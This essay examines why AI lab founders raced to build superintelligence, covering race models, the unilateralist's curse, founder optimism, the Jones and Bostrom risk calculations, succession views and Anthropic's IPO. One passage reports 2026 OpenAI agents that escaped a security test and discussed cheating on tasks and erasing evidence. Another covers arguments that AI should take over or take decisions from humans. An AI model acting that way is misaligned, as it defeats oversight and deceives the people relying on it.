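People disagree a lot about the fourth premise because nobody can rerun history without OpenAI. In early 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that people worried about AI had wanted to let DeepMind go slowly and get everything right, and that OpenAI's founding had wrecked this plan. Forecasters had moved their expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. Alexander thought this was probably an overreaction, but if the new date was correct, alignment researchers had eight years left instead of twenty. One reader of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, doubted that OpenAI had accelerated anything by more than 12 months. Another pointed out that Nvidia, the big technology companies and the universities had never been trying to avoid a race.

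A year would still matter if it came at the end, when researchers have the most dangerous systems to study. A lab can also speed up the race without moving fast itself. A rumor about Anthropic's unreleased chatbot, for example, reportedly hurried OpenAI into launching ChatGPT. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues more generally that people who favor racing wrongly assume their opponents will race whatever happens, when one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

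An AI race does harm beyond speeding up development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it also takes money and people away from safety research and encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. New labs may cause some of this harm even if they bring no new resources. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources toward speed.

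### Why careful teams cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how a race to build AI could make every team less careful. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI works equals the winning team's safety level, and if it doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

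A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures hostility and ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Take the simplest case, in which nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ is the largest possible difference in skill. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, where s is the safety level everyone has chosen. But with n equal teams, this one had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous by ε for no benefit. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

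s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this is greater than 1, every team chooses total safety. Otherwise, more teams and more hostility both lower s. A team with four rivals will probably lose, so its own carelessness endangers it only one time in five. It also has more to gain from skimping on safety if it hates the thought of a rival winning.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which teams know their own skill or everyone's. With μ = 1, so that a team can just make up the largest gap in skill by dropping all its precautions, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

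| Teams | Hostility (e) | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These are not forecasts. Knowledge is dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader who can see a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead. More teams make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

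This weakens the "better us" argument, because people usually start a lab when they think a rival's success would be terrible. Musk dreaded a win for DeepMind, and Altman wanted to reach superintelligence before Google. In the model, such people both add a team and increase the hostility between teams. The break-even example also treated the chance of leading and the benefit of leading as independent, but in the model every precaution lowers a team's score and therefore its chance of leading. A lab careful enough to cut the risk by 10 points may not have a 30% chance of leading.

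The model leaves out repeated choices, agreements between teams, and government. It also gives every team the same preferences, so it can't be used to test whether some founders are more careful than others. A commenter on *AI Arms Race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, objected that developers need some safety just to make a product that works. That's true of ordinary reliability, but it's less reassuring when an AI behaves well only until it is capable enough to resist its makers.

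*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason why the fear of dying doesn't stop the teams. A catastrophe would kill the founders whether they or their rivals caused it, so that risk cancels out when they compare building superintelligence with leaving it to rivals, and only the fear of being second remains. But the risk cancels out completely only if a founder's own decision doesn't change the odds of a catastrophe, and in the example above it changes them by 3 points.

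Companies can also race without being indifferent to a large danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes two companies that can each speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. When the hazard is low enough, racing at full speed is a stable outcome, and two companies that start level can't sustain a permanent joint slowdown. Even when safety research can go almost as fast as AI development, some hazards are still low enough for the companies to race.

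Experiments with real people have had similar results. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one such game, in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development moves a company forward 1 step, while unsafe development moves it 1.5 steps but raises its risk of a setback. The race ends after a number of rounds that the players don't know, and the leader wins a prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a similar race and found that players responded to what their opponent had just done, and that those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development.

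The stakes in a game are tiny, and under these rules a setback hurts only the company that took the risk. Still, this is worrying for anyone who hopes to start a more careful lab, because a new lab almost always starts behind.

### The most optimistic person acts

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could lead to an explosion of unprecedented power. He vowed to tell no one, but when war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in his colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

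Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use Rotblat's decision as a possible example of a general problem. When any one of several groups can start a project that affects everyone, such projects will go ahead too often, even if every group wants what is best for the world. Each group makes some error in judging the project, and the group that goes ahead is usually the most optimistic.

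Suppose ten groups could each start an AI project that is too dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues get a similar result when people's errors in estimating a project's value follow a bell curve. If the project's net harm is as large as the typical error, each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good project, and with four people the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

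The 65% depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. AI founders didn't, since many of them had read the same books and argued with the same people. If all ten groups always made the same mistake together, the chance would stay at 10%. The real chance is presumably somewhere in between.

Bostrom and colleagues also assume that the project is equally good or bad whoever does it, which the "better us" argument denies. But the selection works in much the same way without this assumption. Each group asks whether it would be good if *we* built superintelligence, rather than whether superintelligence is a good idea. The groups that say yes will tend to include those that most overrate their own care, judgment or chance of winning.

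The curse does support the founders' claim that staying out would achieve very little. If one of the ten groups drops out, the chance that somebody proceeds falls only from 65% to 61%. With a hundred groups, somebody is practically certain to proceed. But a founder can be right about the effect of staying out and still be wrong about being the best person to join.

One remedy doesn't require the groups to talk to each other. Before acting, each group should ask what it would believe if it knew that all the others had considered the question and decided not to act. This raises the bar for acting. In one of the paper's examples, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, but each of four people should act only on an estimate above 1, which is one typical error higher. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* makes the related point that the curse isn't an unavoidable flaw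 of collective action and doesn't affect people who reason properly about their own fallibility.

There is little sign that the founders did this. It would also have been hard, because they couldn't easily tell who had decided not to act. Bostrom and colleagues mention that some people who think a project is a bad idea never acquire the ability to do it, so their opinions are missing when the people who could do it compare views. Yudkowsky gave up his early designs for this sort of reason. By 2015 the people with the skills and money to start a lab were already an optimistic group.

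Sometimes such a group does agree to wait. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped work on recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers, and the moratorium held until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines the following February.

One serious objection is that progress often comes from people who ignore the consensus. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede it isn't clear the world would be better off if everyone had followed their advice throughout history. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most of his colleagues presumably wouldn't have. I find this objection persuasive for most inventions, where people can notice a mistake and fix it, but much less persuasive for a mistake that kills everyone, because all our past successes come from a world where no such mistake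 had happened.

### The warnings you had to dismiss

MIRI's leaders give a harsher account of how the founders were selected. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that, long before today's AI companies, anyone who hoped to build truly intelligent machines knew MIRI's warnings as "the ones you needed to dismiss". The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says most of the people running the leading labs had seen the arguments, which its authors know because they spoke to many of them beforehand. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, also from *If Anyone Builds It*, says people who really understood the threat didn't start AI companies, and those who started them had somehow convinced themselves that it would be fine.

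The first half of this is well supported. Legg argued with Yudkowsky in 2008, Amodei did in 2013, and both went on to found AI companies. But the second half is circular if starting a company is proof that someone didn't understand. There are also other reasons to reject MIRI's conclusions. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, notes that many people who later became interested in AI safety accepted the basics of MIRI's view, but plenty didn't. Some of those who disagreed never founded a company, so they had none to justify. And MIRI's own founder tried to build superintelligence in 2000, then spent years hoping to build a safe one before anyone else did, so a person could know the warnings and still plan to build it.

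"Dismiss" is also too strong for several founders, who acknowledged a large risk and went ahead. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at between 10% and 25%. If Anyone Builds It compares this to bridges, which engineers generally design to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. The comparison is good if the choice is between building the bridge and not building it. Amodei would answer that someone else is already building a worse bridge and everyone will have to cross it. That answer depends on the first premise.

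### How confident are people who start companies?

The best-known evidence on founders' overconfidence is about much smaller businesses. In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed 2,994 Americans who had typically become business owners about a year earlier. Most had started their businesses, and most of the rest had bought them. The owners estimated the odds of success for their own business and for "any business like yours".

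On average, they gave themselves 8.1 chances in 10 of success, and similar businesses 5.9. A third said their own success was certain. 68% thought their chances were better than those of similar businesses, and only 5% thought they were worse. Earlier studies had found that between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years.

Some of these people may have had good reasons to be confident, but Cooper and colleagues also found that badly prepared owners were about as hopeful as well-prepared ones. Factors such as education, experience and starting capital together explained only about 1% of the differences in how the owners rated their chances.

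The owners were surveyed after they had committed themselves, so we can't tell from the results whether optimistic people start businesses or starting a business makes people optimistic. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the second effect may explain much of the owners' optimism. Psychologists call it post-decisional bolstering, the tendency to exaggerate how good a choice was after making it. Researchers had already found it among people choosing jobs, supporting political candidates and betting on horses.

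These numbers don't apply directly to AI founders, because nearly half of the businesses were shops, and the owners were predicting whether their business would survive, not whether it would be safe. The AI founders' confidence in their businesses has mostly proved justified. The gap between 8.1 and 5.9 is more relevant, because the third premise is also a comparison with similar companies. The founders of all four later labs thought they would be more responsible than the existing labs, but only one lab can be the safest. Some of them may still be right, since a newer lab can be better than the one its founders left.

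There is some ambiguous evidence of bolstering among the AI founders. Altman wrote his bluntest warning before OpenAI existed and sounded much less worried once he was running it. But Legg and Amodei both gave their alarming estimates of the danger after they had founded their companies.

The "someone worse" has also changed. If Anyone Builds It observes that AI researchers now often say China will build superintelligence if they don't, which isn't what people said when OpenAI began. Altman named Google in his email. When people change their reason but keep their conclusion, it's natural to suspect that they reached the conclusion first. A less cynical explanation is that China had no obvious contender in 2015 and now has several.

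Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, imagines a future species reading everything that today's AI developers have written about the danger. He thinks it would conclude that they were "poisoned by the conviction that they had no choice". It's hard to say whether the developers talked themselves into this conviction or accurately described their situation, because by 2026 both may be true.

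### What a careful lab can do that outsiders can't

Defenders of the careful labs have two main replies, both of which claim that a careful lab can reduce the risk even if it never leads. If Anthropic's existence makes every other lab a little safer, its benefit no longer depends on a 30% chance of winning. In the example, making the other labs just 1 point safer would reduce the risk by 0.7 points on average, enough to make joining the better choice.

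The first reply is Anthropic's point that some dangers appear only in the most capable models. There is now good evidence for this, from behavior that nobody could have studied in the systems of 2015. The OpenAI agents that escaped from their security test in 2026 exchanged tens of thousands of messages, which, according to Thompson, included discussions of how to cheat on their tasks and erase the evidence.

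But researchers haven't run out of things to learn from weaker systems. Alexander quoted one researcher who thought that speeding up had made sense around 2018, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but that it no longer did. A reader of Astral Codex Ten who works on AI safety replied that it hadn't made sense even then, because researchers still didn't understand the insides of AlexNet, the image-recognition program from 2012. And even if safety research needs frontier models, safety researchers don't necessarily need to train them. METR, for example, studied the pace of progress at Anthropic using the company's internal data. But a lab has to let outside researchers in, and it can choose what they see.

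The second reply is that a careful company in the lead can change what other companies do and what the law requires. The best example is Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, after which its main rivals published similar ones. Anthropic also endorsed California's 2025 law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. We can't tell how much the endorsement mattered, but a company that builds these models can at least tell legislators that it could comply.

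Rivals are easier to persuade to copy a published policy than one that would make them lose their lead. The If Anyone Builds It essay *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* argues that competition rewards cutting corners. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people after managers played down a flaw they knew about, yet both companies are still giants. If careless companies don't fail by themselves, that's a reason to want a careful one in the race, but also to expect it to come under pressure to cut corners. According to the same essay, Anthropic has altered its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it couldn't meet them.

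The essay also criticizes what Anthropic has asked of lawmakers. Amodei told Congress that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release, and compared them to cars and airplanes, which are useful but can kill people if badly designed. He added that the standards should ideally encourage innovation in safety rather than slow progress. If Anyone Builds It calls the comparison disingenuous, coming from someone who thinks there is a 10% to 25% chance of a civilizational catastrophe. On the other hand, legislators might have ignored a witness who asked for much more, and Amodei was asking them to regulate his own company.

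A reputation for safety clearly helps a lab attract people who care about safety. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had left OpenAI for Anthropic for that reason. When he quit, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He is only one person, and plenty of his colleagues stayed, including some who shared his fears. But he had worked at both labs, and he no longer thought the difference between them was big enough.

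## What good did the founders expect, and what worldviews made the risk seem worth taking?

The founders feared superintelligence, but they also expected it to cure diseases, speed up science and make everyone much richer. Without those hopes, they could have spent their careers trying to stop it. If the hopes are realistic, even a cautious person might accept some danger to fulfill them.

### The promised benefits

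Hassabis has made much the same promise since 2010, when he planned to solve intelligence and then everything else. In April 2025 he told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that AI might help end disease within about a decade, and he talked about "radical abundance", meaning an end to scarcity. His choices fit these words fairly well. DeepMind spent years predicting the shapes of proteins, and in 2021 he founded a separate company, Isomorphic Labs, to design drugs with AI.

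The most detailed forecast is Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, forming what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks they could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

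This estimate starts from Amodei's claim that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. One example is CRISPR. Biologists had known about it in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. The same few people often make several such discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. He therefore expects a large supply of brilliant researchers to make these discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doubts they could go a hundred times as fast, because cells take time to grow and some experiments can't start until others finish.

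He thinks medicine could then prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, cure most mental illness, and raise the human lifespan to about 150. After that, medicine might improve fast enough for most people now alive to live as long as they like. He calls all of this guesswork. The AI he imagined could also prove unsolved mathematical theorems, which real AI systems now do, but nobody has yet cured cancer with one.

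Altman's predictions are vaguer and grander. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post from June 2025, he expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He suggests that people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonizing space the next. He does say that people need to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince readers everything would be fine, when by default it wouldn't be.

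Hopeful essays are weak evidence of motive, because they also attract investors and staff. In September 2025 Altman wrote that 10 gigawatts of computing power might let AI cure cancer or tutor every student on earth, and that nobody wanted to choose between the two, "so let's go build". He was raising money for data centers at the time. Amodei wrote that he and Anthropic had said little about the benefits of AI, partly because AI companies that talk about them can sound like propagandists.

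Altman's spending is better evidence. MIT Technology Review reported in 2023 that he had put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a start-up trying to add ten years to healthy human life. He could have profited from the investment too, but it suggests that he is serious about extending life, since the company's work doesn't depend on anyone building superintelligence.

### How much risk are riches worth?

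Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, was interested in people like Altman who both cheer for AI and warn of doom. According to SIEPR, the Stanford policy institute where he is a senior fellow, he did some rough calculations, and the results surprised him.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with an AI that makes people 10% richer every year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year they use it. Another year is worth the risk as long as

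yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

He measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. Americans act as if a year of life were worth about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 each, so the value is about 6. If the yearly risk is 1%, the expected loss in the first year is 1% × 6 = 6%, which is less than the 10% gain, so the risk is worth taking. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is 12%, which is more than the gain, and people should never switch the AI on.

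As people get richer, they value a year of life more and extra money less. They should stop when the value of a year reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, which economists call logarithmic utility, people should keep going for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, even though there is a one in three chance that humanity dies along the way.

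Many economists think extra income loses its value faster than that. One version of Jones's formula sets well-being at 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Well-being is 6 today. Doubling everyone's income raises it to 6.5, and even infinite income raises it only to 7. Under this formula, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

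Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone immediately or succeeds for good. These are the highest risks of extinction worth taking:

| How fast extra income loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespan | Infinite income | Infinite income and doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Faster (7 − 1/c) | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
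| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If incomes otherwise stood still, infinite income would raise the score from 6 to 7, so people should risk at most one chance in seven, or about 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring half of the benefit anyway, which halves the limit to 7.1%. Longer lives make such a difference because, in this model, an extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra dollar does.

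In the lower two rows, the risks that Musk (10% to 20%) and Amodei (10% to 25%) reportedly see are too high to accept even in return for infinite wealth, but acceptable if AI doubles the human lifespan. So unless extra income stays unusually valuable as people get richer, the founders' gamble is worth taking only if Amodei is roughly right about medicine.

This comparison favors the founders because Jones compares using AI now with never using it. He acknowledges that waiting might be better if safety research can lower the risk, and Houlden, who extended the model in 2024, found in a corrected version that a pause is best in some cases. That research is unfinished. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger said the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population.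 Many people think extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than the table suggests.

The model implies that rich people should be the least willing to risk their lives for extra income, because they gain the least from it. If the founders are willing to take a large risk, they presumably want something other than more money to spend.

### Bostrom's risky operation

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made many people worry about superintelligence, has since written the most elaborate argument for building it fairly soon. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously.

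He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years, dying mostly from accidents and other external causes. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, building it immediately lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

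People can also wait for safer methods. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and 80% of them would have survived an immediate launch, so about 2% of people die because of the delay, which roughly cancels the benefit. Bostrom's exact calculation gives a best delay of eight months. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is more than nine years.

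These answers can change drastically with the assumptions. If the risk is 50% and research cuts it by only 0.1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, because waiting barely reduces the risk. But if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 142 years, because the centuries of extra life then count for little. It would be unwise to base a decision about humanity's survival on a number this sensitive to assumptions.

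Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He wants developers to reach AGI quickly, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before they deploy it fully, because they can learn most about a system's safety once they have it. He warns that a badly run pause could drive the work into secret or less careful projects, and he says his paper doesn't support any particular policy by itself. A short pause at the end would suit the labs, but he notes that the leading lab is only a few months ahead, so it couldn't pause for long without losing its lead.

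Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarized Bostrom's paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*. He wrote in the heading that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it". He was describing Bostrom's view and may not share it. The paper came too late to influence any of the foundings, but it quantifies a hope the founders already had.

### Who agreed to the operation?

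A patient can refuse surgery, and the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all. He concedes that requiring everyone on earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. The same objection applies to Jones, whose model has an imaginary planner choose for everyone.

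Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He doesn't cite a survey, but there is some evidence that many people don't want very long lives. When the Pew Research Center asked American adults in 2013 whether they would have treatments to slow aging and live to at least 120, 56% said no. Some of them may have imagined decades of frailty, which Amodei isn't promising.

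People also have different amounts to gain from superintelligence. Bostrom points out that the old, sick and poor should generally want it sooner than the young and comfortable. A 25-year-old and an 85-year-old could therefore disagree about when to build it even if both understood the odds.

Bostrom considers only people who are alive now. Häggström finds this odd for someone who helped make future generations a central concern, and he thinks Bostrom can use the limitation to disown the paper's reckless conclusions. That seems too harsh, since Bostrom states the limitation in the first pages. But if future people count, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive today, and a much longer delay might be worthwhile.

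The best defense is that nobody agreed to the status quo either. Someone dying of cancer this year might gladly take the risk, and a ban would make that choice for them too. This is a good reason for a legitimate government to weigh both sides, but not for a company to make the decision.

### The beliefs behind the hopes

The founders' hopes draw heavily on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as aging. Amodei looks forward to "biological freedom", in which people control their weight, appearance and reproduction. Altman wrote in 2017 that humans would be the first species to design their own descendants, and hoped that people would merge with AI rather than fade away. Musk co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, partly so that people could keep up with AI. People who think technology can cure aging see a deadly risk in not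 developing it.

Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, usually supports more caution. In Jones's model, caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI brings only infinite wealth. But it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91% if AI also doubles lifespans, because all later generations would benefit too. Musk said in 2022 that a leading book on longtermism closely matched his philosophy. This belief could help explain his early warnings, but it doesn't settle whether he should build AI or try to stop it.

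The belief that AI is inevitable better explains why the founders build it. Altman made this argument in his first email to Musk about OpenAI, and Amodei writes that AI's basic development and many of its benefits seem inevitable because powerful market forces drive them. If that's true, a founder has less reason to feel guilty about the danger, but he also can't take much credit for the cures, since someone else would have found them. He can only claim to make them arrive sooner or more safely. Speed could matter a great deal, because about 62 million people die every year, but these founders also say that going too fast is dangerous.

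Curiosity can motivate researchers without any of these arguments. In 2015 The New Yorker described Bostrom asking Geoffrey Hinton, Sutskever's teacher, why he kept doing research he expected governments to misuse. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He was echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who said after the war that scientists go ahead with anything "technically sweet" and argue about it afterwards. Hinton didn't found a lab, but his explanation is believable because he had worked on neural networks for decades when they were unfashionable. Hassabis's plan to carry on at a university if DeepMind failed suggests a similar motive.

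### Should AI replace us?

The succession view is stranger, because it makes losing control sound acceptable. Its best-known defender is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the method of training an AI with rewards. He also used to lead a DeepMind research office in Canada. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to think that succession is inevitable:

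1. Nobody speaks for all of humanity or can make everyone follow one plan.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. The most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

Sutton suggested that people could think of AIs as their offspring and be proud of them.

The first reason is too strong, since governments have managed to restrict chemical weapons and the gases that destroy the ozone layer. The fourth is plausible for a large gap in intelligence, though among humans the cleverest people are rarely the most powerful. Even if all four are correct, they show only that AI will take over, which could still be terrible. The comparison with children is weaker than it seems, because parents don't usually expect their children to cause their deaths.

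This view explains the founders' choices poorly. Musk says he fell out with Larry Page over it, and Altman hopes humans will merge with AI, which would at least keep them part of the future. But the view can still matter if some of the people around a founder hold it, even if he doesn't.

### What researchers told Jasmine Sun

Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, interviewed researchers at the AI labs, some of them friends, off the record about how AI would affect the world. She told 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, that almost all of them had no idea what advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs and doesn't think much about AI. They expected AI to displace huge numbers of jobs within a few years, and it wasn't unusual for a researcher to think it had a 10% chance of killing everybody.

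When Sun asked why they were building it anyway, they most often said they hoped to cure all disease, live forever, and have cheap goods and a life of leisure. Many also argued that it was better for them to build it than for someone else to. Some wanted a financial stake in the future in case ordinary work stopped paying.

Sun found the succession view only among a minority, mostly in a mild form she calls "successionist-lite". At one conference, a man told her he was less worried about what would happen to humans than about "the monkeys" still being in charge. Another influential person was more interested in what AIs would be doing with each other in 1,000 years than in what would happen to people next year. Sun stresses that such views aren't common in the labs, but thinks they make it harder to agree even that humans should stay in control.

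Nobody can check off-the-record interviews, and Sun doesn't say how many she did or claim that her sample was representative. Most of her subjects were employees who joined existing companies rather than founding them. Still, they had less reason to perform for her than a chief executive has in public, and they gave much the same reasons as the founders.

She also noticed that researchers in San Francisco are excited about living on a universal basic income, while most Americans want to work. People keep asking her where the promised cancer cure is. A founder who thinks he is taking a risk on everyone's behalf may be taking it for a future many people don't want.

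### Is this one ideology, or a religion?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, argue in a 2024 paper that these worldviews belong together. They call them the TESCREAL bundle, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The less familiar names refer to older movements that hoped for limitless self-improvement, an intelligence explosion, and a future in space. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They say the bundle's promise of utopia drives the race to AGI and lets companies excuse the harm they do on the way.

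Transhumanism has some historical links to eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. But people can use the word without sharing all of his beliefs. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh argued in 2023 that the TESCREAL label resembled a conspiracy theory and ignored the left-wing history of the ideas it covers.

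The bundle also contains people who want opposite things. Many effective altruists want to slow AI down, and Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist movement, wants to ban superintelligence. Gebru and Torres could answer that he disagrees mainly about timing. Bostrom gives this some support by noting that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares seem to favor building it eventually. Sun describes several Silicon Valley tribes that quarrel with each other but nearly all believe technological progress is good. The claim that they share this belief is a more modest version of the theory and easier to defend. Axios (2026) similarly described the tech sector as "gripped" by a vision of AI that came from science fiction.

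Gebru and Torres have another argument that doesn't depend on the history of eugenics or transhumanism. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a particular job, but nobody can fully test one that is supposed to do everything. They would rather companies built the first kind.

Other critics compare hopes for superintelligence to religion. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that these hopes resemble Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world, in which believers escape their bodies and live forever in a transformed world. The founders have sometimes encouraged the comparison. Altman wrote in 2013 that the most successful founders are on a mission to create "something closer to a religion". The Atlantic reported in 2023 that Sutskever had burned a wooden effigy representing a misaligned AI at a company retreat.

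Amodei warned in 2024 that seeing practical goals in religious terms was dangerous, and complained about AI leaders who talk like prophets "leading their people to salvation". Häggström thinks Amodei later fell into the same habit. At the end of a 2026 essay on AI's dangers, Amodei wrote that humanity has a way of finding the strength to prevail at the last minute, and Häggström took this as a sign that Amodei sees himself as a superhero.

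The resemblance may help explain why people devote their lives to AI, but it doesn't show whether they are wrong. A prediction can sound religious and still come true, and some of the wilder claims about what AI would do already have. As Häggström says in defense of people who warn about extinction, it's hard to discuss a country of geniuses in a datacenter without sounding like a science fiction fan.

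### The quarrel over who should decide

In November 2026 the labs publicly disputed whether humans should stay in control of AI. Axios reported on November 25, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, both spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

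Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that letting it do a task, such as driving a car, is different from letting it govern society. Axios stood by its report.

People can want a very capable AI to make some decisions without wanting it to replace us. A patient, for example, might reasonably prefer an AI's diagnosis to a doctor's. Altman and Wang also had something to gain from making a competitor look extreme. But Amodei's distinction gets harder to apply as AI becomes more capable. A government could delegate thousands of separate tasks, each for a sensible reason, until its officials no longer understood enough to overrule the machines.

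## How much does money explain?

Six days before Axios reported that quarrel, Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. Buyers had paid $83 each for 980 million shares, which raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Greed explains some founders and some decisions much better than others, even though sums this large make it look like the obvious reason to build something that you say could kill everyone.

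### What the founders own

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company, as Lichtenberg worked out in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026). They have all pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. What that leaves them depends on the share price:

| Share price | When | Average founder's stake | Total pledge by all seven | What each would keep |
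|---|---|---|---|---|
| $58.90 | Private round, spring 2026 | $14 billion | $79 billion | $2.8 billion |
| $83.00 | Public offering, November 18 | $20 billion | $112 billion | $4.0 billion |
| $114.44 | Morning of December 4 | $28 billion | $154 billion | $5.5 billion |

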